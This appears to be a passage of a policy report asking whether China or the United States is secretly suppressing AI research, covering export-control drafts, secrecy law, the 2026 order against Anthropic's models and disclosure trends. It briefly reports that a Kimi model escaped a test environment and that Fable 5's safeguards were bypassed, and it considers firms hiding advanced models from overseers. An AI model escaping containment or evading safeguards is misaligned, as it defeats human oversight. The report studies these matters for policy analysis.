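Neither government recognised the book's importance when releasing it. The Soviet censors may not have been careless in 1962, because the method became so valuable only later, when designers had computers to do the calculations and a reason to build an aircraft around the results.

The Soviet Union had no secret lead in stealth aircraft, so an outsider who inferred this from the book's publication would have been right, but the inference would have been unreliable. Officials approved the book because they did not see what it was for, and they might have approved it even if another ministry had been running a secret stealth project without their knowledge.

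### How the cases compare

The table scores each case on the argument's four premises. The Visibility score reflects whether outsiders noticed that a state was holding research back.

| Case | Was the state secretly ahead? | Recognition | Motive | Power | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, United States, from 1940 | Not when the silence began | Yes, by physicists | Yes | Yes, with authors' consent | Yes |
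| Differential cryptanalysis, United States, 1974–1990 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, over one company | Partly; critics misread the silence |
| Public-key cryptography, Britain, 1970–1997 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | None over Americans | No |
| Public-key cryptography, United States, from 1976 | Possibly | Too late for the main papers | Yes, but overestimated | Weak | Yes |
| Centrifuges, American request to allies, 1960–1961 | No | Yes | Yes, because of third countries | Yes, with allies' consent | Yes, through leaks |
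| Stealth, Soviet Union, 1962 | No | No | Not tested | Yes | Nothing to notice |

The argument from open publication depends on a state being secretly ahead and meeting all four premises, and no row in the table fully fits that description. Fission comes closest, because the United States had already decided to expand its bomb project by the time Flyorov noticed the missing papers. In the two cases where a state was certainly ahead, outsiders either noticed nothing or drew the wrong conclusion from what they saw.

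The table cannot give a reliable success rate for suppression. Fission, differential cryptanalysis and centrifuges, three of the six rows, could count as successes, at least for some years. Even if the six cases had been drawn at random, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 12% to 88%. They were not drawn at random, and nobody knows the total number of secret leads. The total number of papers is known for the NSA's review scheme, with two objections in about 46 papers, but the scheme covers only authors who chose to take part.

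This selection of cases makes suppression look less successful and easier to notice than it is. Historians can study only the cases that somebody leaked, declassified or rediscovered, so a method that a state still keeps secret can't appear in the table. Davida and Nicolai are famous because they fought their secrecy orders and won. The comment on Schneier's post cites the Federation of American Scientists' count of 5,915 such orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2020, and the public knows little about most of them.

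Some omissions have the opposite effect. When a state with a lead lets a useful paper be published and nothing dramatic follows, nobody writes its history. The research in all these cases also turned out to be important, so hindsight makes a censor's job look easier than it was. Five of the six rows concern the United States or Britain, where inventors could complain to newspapers and governments later opened some of their files. A Chinese company that received a similar order would find it much harder to make it public.

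## What China lets its AI laboratories publish

Chinese laboratories have published much of their best work since January 2025, although their government could have stopped them. Over the same period, Beijing has tightened its control over the laboratories' staff and over the sale of AI companies. In October 2026 it also proposed export licences for the most advanced models.

### Why laboratories short of chips give their models away

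DeepSeek's success with its open-weight model R1 in January 2025 changed minds at other Chinese companies. Z.ai (Zhipu) had kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, one of its directors, said R1 showed that a company could become famous by giving its model away and still earn money from an API. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) also quotes him as saying that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API".

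DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. Kimi K3 beat every rival in a blind test of front-end coding (writing the parts of a website that users see). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still let Moonshot release such a capable model openly.

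On 17 July, the day after the launch, President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech that called on countries to "encourage open source and openness". The phrase goes back to a 2017 government plan, which predates the current kind of language model. Webster points out that Xi's next point was about security and control, and that he ended with a warning about losing control of AI. Xi endorsed openness and security without ranking them, so an official could cite the speech to support either releasing the next model or withholding it. Some observers nevertheless took the speech as a promise that open releases would continue.

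This record consists mostly of weights and, as ChinaTalk (2026) notes in an analysis of the October proposal, model architectures. DeepSeek's papers on efficient training are better evidence about a secret programme because they describe methods.

Openness suits a country short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. According to Cheung and Wang, the four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion. A laboratory with few chips struggles to serve its customers while training its next model. If it releases the weights, customers can run the model on their own machines, and developers elsewhere may improve it for free. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their products to the published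 weights. They need the help, because Liang says it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's.

The government benefits too. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the new World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and mainly offers them access to Chinese models. Zhang Huibin, a professor at a Chinese law university, expects countries that adopt the models to accept Chinese technical standards as well.

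Cheung and Wang argue that open weights also serve Chinese security, because ministries, banks and the army can run them offline on classified data. That explains why Beijing wants the weights inside China, but not why it allows their publication, since a company could give its weights to the army without publishing them. An engineer at Zhipu told them that officials are calm for a simpler reason, which is that hardly anyone has enough hardware to threaten China with such a model, and the United States, which does, already has better ones.

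These reasons for releasing weights would still apply if Beijing had a secret programme, but they explain DeepSeek's training papers less well. A Chinese programme that had come close to AGI with a twentieth of America's computing power would probably have used unusually efficient methods. American laboratories could apply those methods on far more chips, so the programme would have a strong reason not to publish them.

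### Manus, travel permits and the July meetings

Manus, a startup that makes AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), began in China and moved to Singapore. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. China's Commerce Ministry examined the deal, the country's main economic planning agency led a security review, and Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase. The authorities barred two Manus co-founders from leaving China while they investigated, according to a Financial Times report cited in the Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*.

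Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. Beijing had long imposed such rules on nuclear scientists, prominent academics and the heads of state firms. By September it had extended them to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports rely on anonymous sources, who did not know how many people the rules covered.

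A state with a secret programme would want such travel controls because its researchers know unpublished methods, but so would a state that only feared losing its engineers to American companies. If, for illustration, the controls were certain with a programme close to AGI and 60% likely without one, seeing them would raise the probability of such a programme from 5% to about 8%. The controls also do not protect methods that the researchers have already posted online.

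Reuters reported in July that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to the most advanced models. Two of its sources said the limits might apply only to future models. It was unclear whether the limits would ever take effect. *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* considers two forms the limits might take. Companies could keep their best models closed, or they could train some abilities out of a model before releasing it. According to Cheung and Wang, officials at the meetings also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

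Chinese legal scholars had already proposed something similar in public. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers of regulation. Developers would only have to file a notice for basic open-source technology. Frontier technology would be subject to export controls and a security assessment, and companies would in principle not open-source technology related to national security. By late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining this approach to ordinary viewers.

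### Announcement 48: what applies now and what is still a draft

Since 2001, China has regularly revised its catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. It added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the app's American business. On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 more entries in Announcement 48, 23 of them in AI. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm, six of the AI entries would be export bans and 17 would require a licence.

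These entries are still a draft. The consultation closed on 15 November, and no final catalogue seems to have appeared by 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the entries as a draft.

Effective immediately, a company must register before exporting a technology in the draft if it is selling ownership to a foreign party, licensing the technology for use abroad or passing control of it to a foreign owner. The third case essentially describes Manus. The ministry can add other cases by notice. The duty also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) lists what exporters must report, including the recipient, the destination, the use and the expected value.

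Registering is different from obtaining a licence. Registration lets officials find out what is leaving the country and guard against risks, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with an interim register. Its earlier *Kimi and Xi* asked whether Beijing had any way to catch a model as dangerous as Mythos before its weights were released, and the register could become a way to do that.

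### Which models would need a licence

The draft's main entry on large models would require a licence to export the core technology of any model that meets at least one of three criteria. Core technology includes the model's weights, source code, architecture and important checkpoints (copies saved partway through training), as well as methods for training or running it more efficiently. ChinaTalk's figures for the first two criteria come from the research group Epoch AI.

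| Test | Released Chinese models that pass it |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ operations in training | None by 20 October 2026; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
| In the global top ten on a public ranking | No official list; Kimi K3 probably passes on coding |

The first number matches one in an American executive order of 2023. Chinese laboratories have so far reached only a fifth of it. Many of them build models that use only a small part of the network for each piece of text, which saves computing power and allows a very large total number of parameters. The second test therefore covers more of their models. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai all have models near or above 1 trillion parameters but none above 2 trillion. Their next releases could exceed that limit, though a laboratory could also deliberately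 stay just below it.

The third test is the vaguest. The rankings may concern overall performance, specialised skills, number of uses, safety or training efficiency, and the draft doesn't name anyone to compile them. A small model that was unusually cheap to train could qualify on efficiency alone. The controls would then cover the kind of method that a secret programme would most want to hide.

The draft would also restrict exports of models according to their training data. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports that it would prohibit exports of models that companies offer as a service after training them on China's "core data", and would require a licence for models trained on the less sensitive "important data". The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the parameter and top-ten tests as applying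 only to models trained on important data. The two law firms, Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal, instead treat the data rule and the three tests as separate. They are more likely to be right, since both work through the individual entries.

The draft exempts AI technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, so published weights such as Kimi K3's would not need a licence. The draft's tests would apply to new models and to the unpublished parts of existing ones.

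The ministry also wants to leave most foreign sales unrestricted. It says in a published Q&A on the draft that companies could still sell access to a restricted model through an API or an app. Installing the model on infrastructure abroad would count as a technology export, but a company using its own overseas cloud could qualify for an automatic licence.

### Whether a first release counts as an export

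The exemption for public material may not cover a model's first release. A model becomes public only when somebody releases it, and that release might itself be an export.

Releasing weights openly appears to count as an export. The ministry's answers include open-sourcing among the "technology exports" that would receive automatic licences. OhmyNews' *중국, AI 모델·에이전트 기술 수출 제한한다*, a Korean commentary, interprets the proposal the same way. Companies have already acted on this interpretation. MiniMax, another Chinese laboratory, said in October that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of some recent and forthcoming models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*.

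DeepSeek had also registered, according to the CCTV commentary account. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) called this approval, which may be too strong, because the account said the companies had completed registration and other procedures. The account didn't name the models, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them would have passed one of the three tests.

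It is unclear whether the draft applies to papers. It covers training methods as well as weights, and people abroad can learn a method from a paper as easily as from a download. But the ministry's answers mention papers only as a way technology has already become public, and posting a paper is not a sale, a licence or a change of control. The registration form does include a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. Until the ministry settles the question, a cautious company lawyer might advise researchers to wait, as Stanford's lawyer advised Martin Hellman's students in 1977. Outsiders would then see fewer papers even though no official had wanted to stop any.

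The proposed automatic licence would make exporting much faster. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that under the ministry's plan, companies could export as soon as they had registered, though Akin notes that the ministry has not released all the details. The ordinary procedure has two stages, which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says can take up to 30 and 15 working days respectively. Outsiders could easily mistake that wait of up to about nine weeks for a routine delay.

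Local officials from both ministries would handle the first stage. They could easily check a parameter count, but they would struggle to recognise a decisive training method without inside knowledge of a secret programme.

### Fewer cyber functions, and a Qwen model without weights

In November 2026 Tencent released its Hy4 model after reducing its cyber functions, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen series without publishing the weights. Ding and Anderson, who reported these changes for Bloomberg, link them to the October draft, which would ban exports of AI tools for attacking critical systems. They mention no official order to any of the three companies.

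The companies had other reasons to be careful. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at the British government's AI Security Institute. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models would become capable of real harm. Before releasing GLM-5.3 in August, Z.ai had carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems. The release came after the July meetings but two months before the draft. The timing fits official pressure, voluntary caution or both.

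Alibaba's decision is harder to interpret. It was the company's second retreat from open weights within a year, after Qwen 3.6. Chinese media reported in January that Alibaba's engineers wanted to release weights in full, while its managers cared more about API revenue. The managers now have another argument, because under the October draft selling API access would need no export licence. A company might therefore keep its weights closed because of the draft, even if no official asked it to.

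### Is Beijing trying to build AGI at all?

Liang has called AGI DeepSeek's destination, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called it his company's ultimate goal. In early 2025, ChinaTalk published a staged debate between a believer and a sceptic about whether the government shares that ambition.

The believer first points out that in spring 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, called for developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, for the AI industry over five years. The next month Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in People's Daily that the world was moving from weak to strong AI.

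The sceptic replies that the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI. A People's Daily article soon after the Politburo meeting used it for systems that can do several kinds of task. The Industry Ministry funded projects labelled AGI, but these were for data centres with 1,024 chips, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The Bank of China's money was also meant for robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials.

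The two also disagree about why China had no cluster of 100,000 chips. The believer blames American export controls. The sceptic answers that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but spread them over many small sites. The sceptic thinks nobody had put them in one place because no investor believed strongly enough in AGI.

ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had the better case but warned that this could change. The sceptic's argument about scattered chips is the most persuasive, because it doesn't depend on how anyone translates a phrase. It is weaker as evidence against a secret programme, which wouldn't appear in a ministry's list of funded projects. But a large cluster would be hard to hide, and it would use chips that Chinese companies say they badly need.

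Evidence since then is mixed. Under the travel rules, China treats leading AI staff much as it treats its nuclear scientists, and in September 2026 Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters. The believer had pointed out that some Chinese thought leaders worried about existential risks from AGI, which would make little sense unless they took very powerful AI seriously. Xi himself has now warned about loss of control, though Webster cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for the point that "control" in such speeches means more than stopping a rogue AI. But Liang's estimate of computing power and the size of the largest known Chinese training run both suggest that China is well behind. Johnson reads Party documents as putting AGI among the top priorities, but this remains a minority view among the writers discussed here. Beijing probably values AI very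 highly without expecting AGI soon, which would be a reason to start from a lower prior for China than the illustrative 5%.

### Four explanations for the same record

| Explanation | What it predicts | What fits | What fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret programme close to AGI | Important training methods stop appearing, even harmless ones | Travel approval; the draft's cover of training methods | Automatic licences for open source; DeepSeek's papers |
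| Fear of cyber misuse | Models lose attack skills or stay closed; other methods still appear | The ban on attack tools; the November releases | Manus; the solar entries |
| Intellectual property and bargaining power | Limits on selling companies, technology and know-how; products still go abroad | Manus; travel approval; the solar and gene-therapy entries | Automatic licences to give weights away free |
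| Company strategy | Companies differ according to how they earn money | Alibaba's changes of course; ByteDance's closed models | Manus and the travel rules, which companies didn't choose |

Several of these explanations can be true together. Protecting intellectual property best explains the rules on people and companies. Global Times' *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* complains that American investment rules led some funds to make Chinese companies leave the country, and that one AI video company moved its whole team and technology from Shenzhen to the United States. Global Times is state media and its account suits the government, but the complaint fits what Beijing did about Manus.

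A commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01 presents the October draft as a source of bargaining power. China can now restrict technologies in which it leads, as Washington does with chips. The Commerce Ministry extended this approach on 30 November, when it announced that certain robots, robot parts and related software would need export licences from 29 December. UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026) notes that American companies depend on Chinese robot parts. Catherine Thorbecke's *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* likewise presents the AI proposal as a demonstration that Beijing could cut off the supply of open models.

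A secret programme and the protection of intellectual property are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because both give Beijing a reason to guard a good training method. A government that wants money or bargaining power should be willing to license the method to a foreign buyer at the right price, or to relax its controls when Washington relaxes its limits on chips, whereas a government close to AGI would probably refuse to sell its decisive method at any price. Outsiders could also check whether the controls cover only AI, because a secret AI programme gives Beijing no reason to restrict other technologies, such as solar panels.

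Fear of misuse is easier to separate from those two. An official worried about hackers has little reason to stop a paper on cheaper training. If such papers disappeared while new open models kept their ability to attack computer systems, fear of misuse would be a poor explanation. Nearly the opposite happened in November, when Tencent and Moonshot reduced that ability in their models but still released them.

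Seeing which companies stop releasing model weights can help distinguish state pressure from company strategy. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and can make money from a closed model. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have fewer chips for serving customers, so they lose more by closing theirs. If all three stopped releasing weights within a few weeks of each other, official pressure would be the most likely cause, though the timing wouldn't reveal the officials' motive. Whether foreigners can still buy access to the closed models is also useful evidence, because a company acting for profit would want their business.

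Everything in the record up to early December 2026 can be explained without a secret programme. The draft's promise of automatic licences is slight evidence against one, since a government close to AGI would take a risk by agreeing in advance to allow open releases as soon as companies registered them. But the promise is not yet law, and the ministry could still drop it from the final catalogue.

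## What the United States can restrict, and what its laboratories withhold themselves

The leading American laboratories already keep most of their training methods secret, for commercial reasons that would apply with or without a secret government programme. Washington has less legal power over papers than Beijing does. But in June 2026 Washington showed that it could get a finished model taken off the market within hours.

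### Which laws could stop a method paper

In 2021 Tim Dettmers, then at the University of Washington, published a way to train and run AI models on less powerful hardware. Mims (2025), in *The Manhattan Project Was Secret. Should America’s AI Work Be Too?*, reports that Dettmers later found that DeepSeek had cited his paper when explaining how it built its models. An American government with a secret programme would have had good reason to stop that paper, but none of the main secrecy laws offered an easy way to do it.

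George Davida and Carl Nicolai received their 1978 orders under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The Act lets the Patent Office, on the advice of a defence agency, forbid an inventor to disclose an invention for a year at a time. The Office can use this power only after someone applies for a patent, so it doesn't affect a researcher who never files an application. American law also gives inventors a year after publishing to apply, so even an author who wants a patent can post the paper first.

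The Atomic Energy Act goes further, because it covers information that the government had no part in producing. Data on nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material count as "restricted data" as soon as somebody writes them down. An AI paper would fall under the Act only if it dealt with those subjects, for example by describing a model trained to design warheads. Other subjects come under the ordinary classification system, which a 2009 executive order limits to information that the government owns, controls or has commissioned.

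American export rules cover technical information as well as goods, and they can treat a conversation with a foreign colleague in California as an export. They exclude information that anyone can obtain freely, and the Commerce Department's guidance has long applied this exclusion even to material that was not public before it was published. An American author can therefore usually take a paper outside the rules by publishing it, while China's October draft leaves it unclear whether a paper's first appearance counts as an export.

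NSDD-189, a directive that President Reagan issued in September 1985, also applies to university research. It says that the results of federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and that officials who need to control such work should classify it. The directive doesn't protect a company's proprietary research, and a president could revoke it.

| Power | What it covers | Could it stop a laboratory's method paper? |
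|---|---|---|
| Invention Secrecy Act | Inventions in patent applications | Only if the authors apply before they publish |
| Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear weapons and nuclear material | Only on those subjects |
| Classification | Information the government owns, controls or commissions | Yes, if the laboratory did the work for the government |
| Export rules | Unpublished technology and software | They can limit private sharing with foreigners, but probably not publication |
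| A new statute | Whatever Congress chose | Only if it survived a constitutional challenge |
| Informal agreement | Whatever the authors accept | Yes |

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that agencies would need a new statute to classify private AI research, because courts expect Congress itself to decide questions of such importance. It adds that a law making authors wait for official clearance would be a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it takes place. Courts presume that such bans violate the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. To overcome that presumption, the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

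In 1979 the US government briefly stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland had pieced the article together from public sources and interviews. The government invoked the Atomic Energy Act, its strongest secrecy law, and in March a federal judge blocked publication. In September, while the magazine was appealing, a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The government dropped its case, and the article came out in November. The case had delayed it by about seven months and made it famous.

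The mathematician Daniel Bernstein later sued for the right to publish an encryption algorithm, as a paper and as source code, without an export licence. A district court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court reached a decision. Mark and Scher point out that other courts therefore don't have to follow *Bernstein*. They nevertheless expect the First Amendment to protect algorithms but probably not weights, and they think judges would more readily accept a licensing system for model releases than a ban on papers.

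American law therefore gives the most protection to explanations of how to train a model, the kind of publication that would most help a well-equipped rival. Congress could more easily stop a company from releasing weights than stop a professor from publishing such an explanation.

A government could avoid the constitutional problem by becoming the laboratory's customer, because researchers who accept a classified contract also accept limits on what they publish. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explains in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to take contracts needed for national defence. She adds that using the Act to take control of AI development would be contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

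### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the first US control on model weights. The rule would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to certain foreign customers. It exempted open weights, in keeping with the exclusion for published information, so a company could have published its weights without a licence.

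In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. More than a year later, a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), still called this a "non-enforcement policy", so the administration may not have formally repealed the rule.

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a private letter about Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models it had just released. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the central passage, which required a licence to export either model to any destination or provide it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. This included Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no quick way to separate foreign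 users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

The letter cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. Lutnick gave this risk as his reason and named China and Russia, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

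The immediate trigger for the order was a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon found it, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation. He also said no interagency review had taken place and none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

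The order restricted access to the models rather than publication. The passage Bloomberg quotes names the models and doesn't mention papers, and Anthropic had never released the models' weights. Even so, the order interpreted the law more broadly than the department had between 2009 and 2014, when it issued opinions that using software over a network was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown thinks the new reasoning could extend to many other AI services. It might also cover unpublished training details that a company shows to foreign employees, but on the ordinary reading the company could still publish those details.

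On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releasing future models.

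The episode is poor evidence for a secret programme, because fear of cyberattacks explains it just as well. A government protecting a lead would also have had little reason to restore foreign customers' access after 18 days.

The episode does show how visible suppression can be when it removes something people are using. The letter was private, but Anthropic announced the shutdown within hours, and a customer with staff in Canada sued. Within a week, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress had sent Lutnick twelve questions, including whether open-weight models that remained unrestricted had the same capability (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). If Lutnick had written about a model that Anthropic had not yet announced, it would have had no customers to complain.

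### A secret review for models, and none in public for papers

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Which models qualify depends on a classified test of their cyber abilities.

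*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) says that a group led by the National Security Agency was to design the process, and that the White House decided to keep the resulting framework secret. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

Companies may feel they have little choice about taking part. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they decline. In June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained about officials "picking the customers". The Center for American Progress calls the result de facto licensing.

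The review applies to closed models. Open-source models are exempt, according to The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), which relays a report by Axios. A government trying to protect a lead would have started with open releases, because they cannot be withdrawn. The exemption is therefore evidence against that motive, but only slight evidence, because the best American models are closed anyway and the government gave up little by exempting open ones.

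Unlike most censors, officials in this arrangement can examine each leading model before the public knows what it can do, and can ask its developer to leave a training method out of the accompanying documents. Such a request would need no law and would probably leave no public trace. Gregory Breit's panel on fission papers and the NSA's request to IBM both depended on this kind of voluntary cooperation. No report suggests that reviewers have made such a request about AI methods.

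No one seems to have publicly proposed in 2026 to classify AI research or to make authors submit papers before publication. Mark and Scher discussed such a scheme in 2025 and called it sound policy, but did not say that lawmakers should make it a priority. The best-documented proposal of autumn 2026 would have the opposite effect. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants companies to tell the federal government more about how AI helps them build new models.

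The administration's new bodies could still change this. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a group under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, which has 120 days to report on AI risks and on standards for advanced models. Its reported charter raises the possibility of requiring laboratories to report security breaches to the government. One of its outside participants is Condoleezza Rice, who as national security adviser confirmed in 2001 that NSDD-189 still applied. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a separate unit, which is meant to keep foreign states and criminals from compromising American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). As reported, neither body is responsible for reviewing papers.

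### What the companies keep back

OpenAI's disclosures shrank well before any of this. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and described its training at length. Three years later, the GPT-4 report left out the architecture, number of parameters, hardware, computing power, dataset construction and training method, according to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026). OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. For later models, the information is spread across launch posts, model pages and system cards (documents that mainly describe a model's abilities and safety tests).

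Anthropic's system cards are similar. They have described the sources of training data in general terms and reported safety tests in detail, but have not given the models' size or the computing power used to train them.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures this kind of disclosure by scoring developers on 100 indicators, including training data, computing power and the effects of their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Google acknowledged that it disclosed nothing publicly on 30 of the indicators. It said that disclosing details of computing power and architecture could reveal trade secrets and help others reverse-engineer its models.

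The average is only a rough guide to how much outsiders can learn about training. It also counts what companies disclose about their energy use and users, which wouldn't help a rival build anything, and the group of companies changes from year to year. But the decline extends beyond companies that Washington might have reason to silence. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, reported in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10²³ operations to train its model, and in 2025 it stopped giving the figure.

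Google DeepMind has also delayed papers. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing current and former researchers, that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and now required more internal approvals. One researcher could not imagine the company publishing the 2017 transformer paper today. In that paper, Google researchers introduced the design behind nearly all large language models. According to Anjney Midha, an investor quoted by Mims, Google's engineers later concluded from their own experiments that very large language models were probably a dead end, but engineers at OpenAI read the published results, drew the opposite conclusion and built GPT-3.

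Google's managers can see from that history how publishing a useful paper may hurt the company. That gave them sufficient reason for the embargo without any instruction from the US government.

A company can publish many results while withholding its methods. OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model on 6 October 2026, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Mathematicians can check these proofs and build on them. A rival laboratory can use them to judge how capable the model is, but it can't learn from them how OpenAI trained the model.

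As evidence about a secret programme, the 722 manuscripts are worth little more than one report of test scores, although counting papers would have made the month look exceptionally open for American research. A state protecting its training methods would have objected to the manuscripts, if at all, because they showed rivals how far ahead OpenAI was.

### A government project, or a company that keeps AGI to itself

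In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission publicly called for a new Manhattan Project to develop AGI, which is the best-known proposal for an American government project. Hastings-Woodhouse describes what a version of this might look like, with all AGI development under direct federal control, but takes no position on whether it is likely or desirable.

She gives two main reasons why a government might want a central project. Private companies develop AI with very little oversight, unlike past nuclear and space programmes. And a study by the research organisation RAND found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their weights. A central project could guard its weights more closely and, if it could not make its system safe, pause without losing customers to a competitor.

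The arguments against secrecy concern what laboratories would lose. Midha told Mims that keeping American research secret would cut laboratories off from work in China and elsewhere. Dettmers hoped to benefit from such work, because DeepSeek had published how it used his method and he could now improve on it. A secure project might also have to exclude foreign researchers. When Lutnick first relaxed his order, he exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, which suggests that the government saw a disadvantage in excluding them.

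If the government took over a laboratory's work, it could classify new training methods without a First Amendment dispute, because it would have commissioned them. The laboratory's published papers might hardly change, since it had already stopped describing its best methods. Customers would be more likely than readers of those papers to notice a difference. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a government using the Defense Production Act might take so much of the available computing power that nobody else could train a leading model. New commercial models would then become rare or stop improving, and companies would have to explain why.

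A company might also reach AGI without the government and tell nobody. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers what laboratories would do with a model capable of AI research. Of the 20 who answered clearly, half expected companies to keep it internal and only a fifth expected them to release it. A company could use the full model to speed up its next project while selling a weaker version. Some participants saw pressures against secrecy, including the need for revenue, leaks by staff and the industry's habit of boasting about its results.

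Twenty people is a small sample, and a model that can do AI research isn't necessarily AGI. Their expectation is still plausible, because companies already keep training methods unpublished for the same commercial reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that policymakers and the public know little about systems that companies use only internally. If a company did hide AGI, the publication record would look almost the same to outsiders as if a state had ordered the secrecy. Officials might not know about the AGI either, because the pre-release review starts only when a company plans a release.

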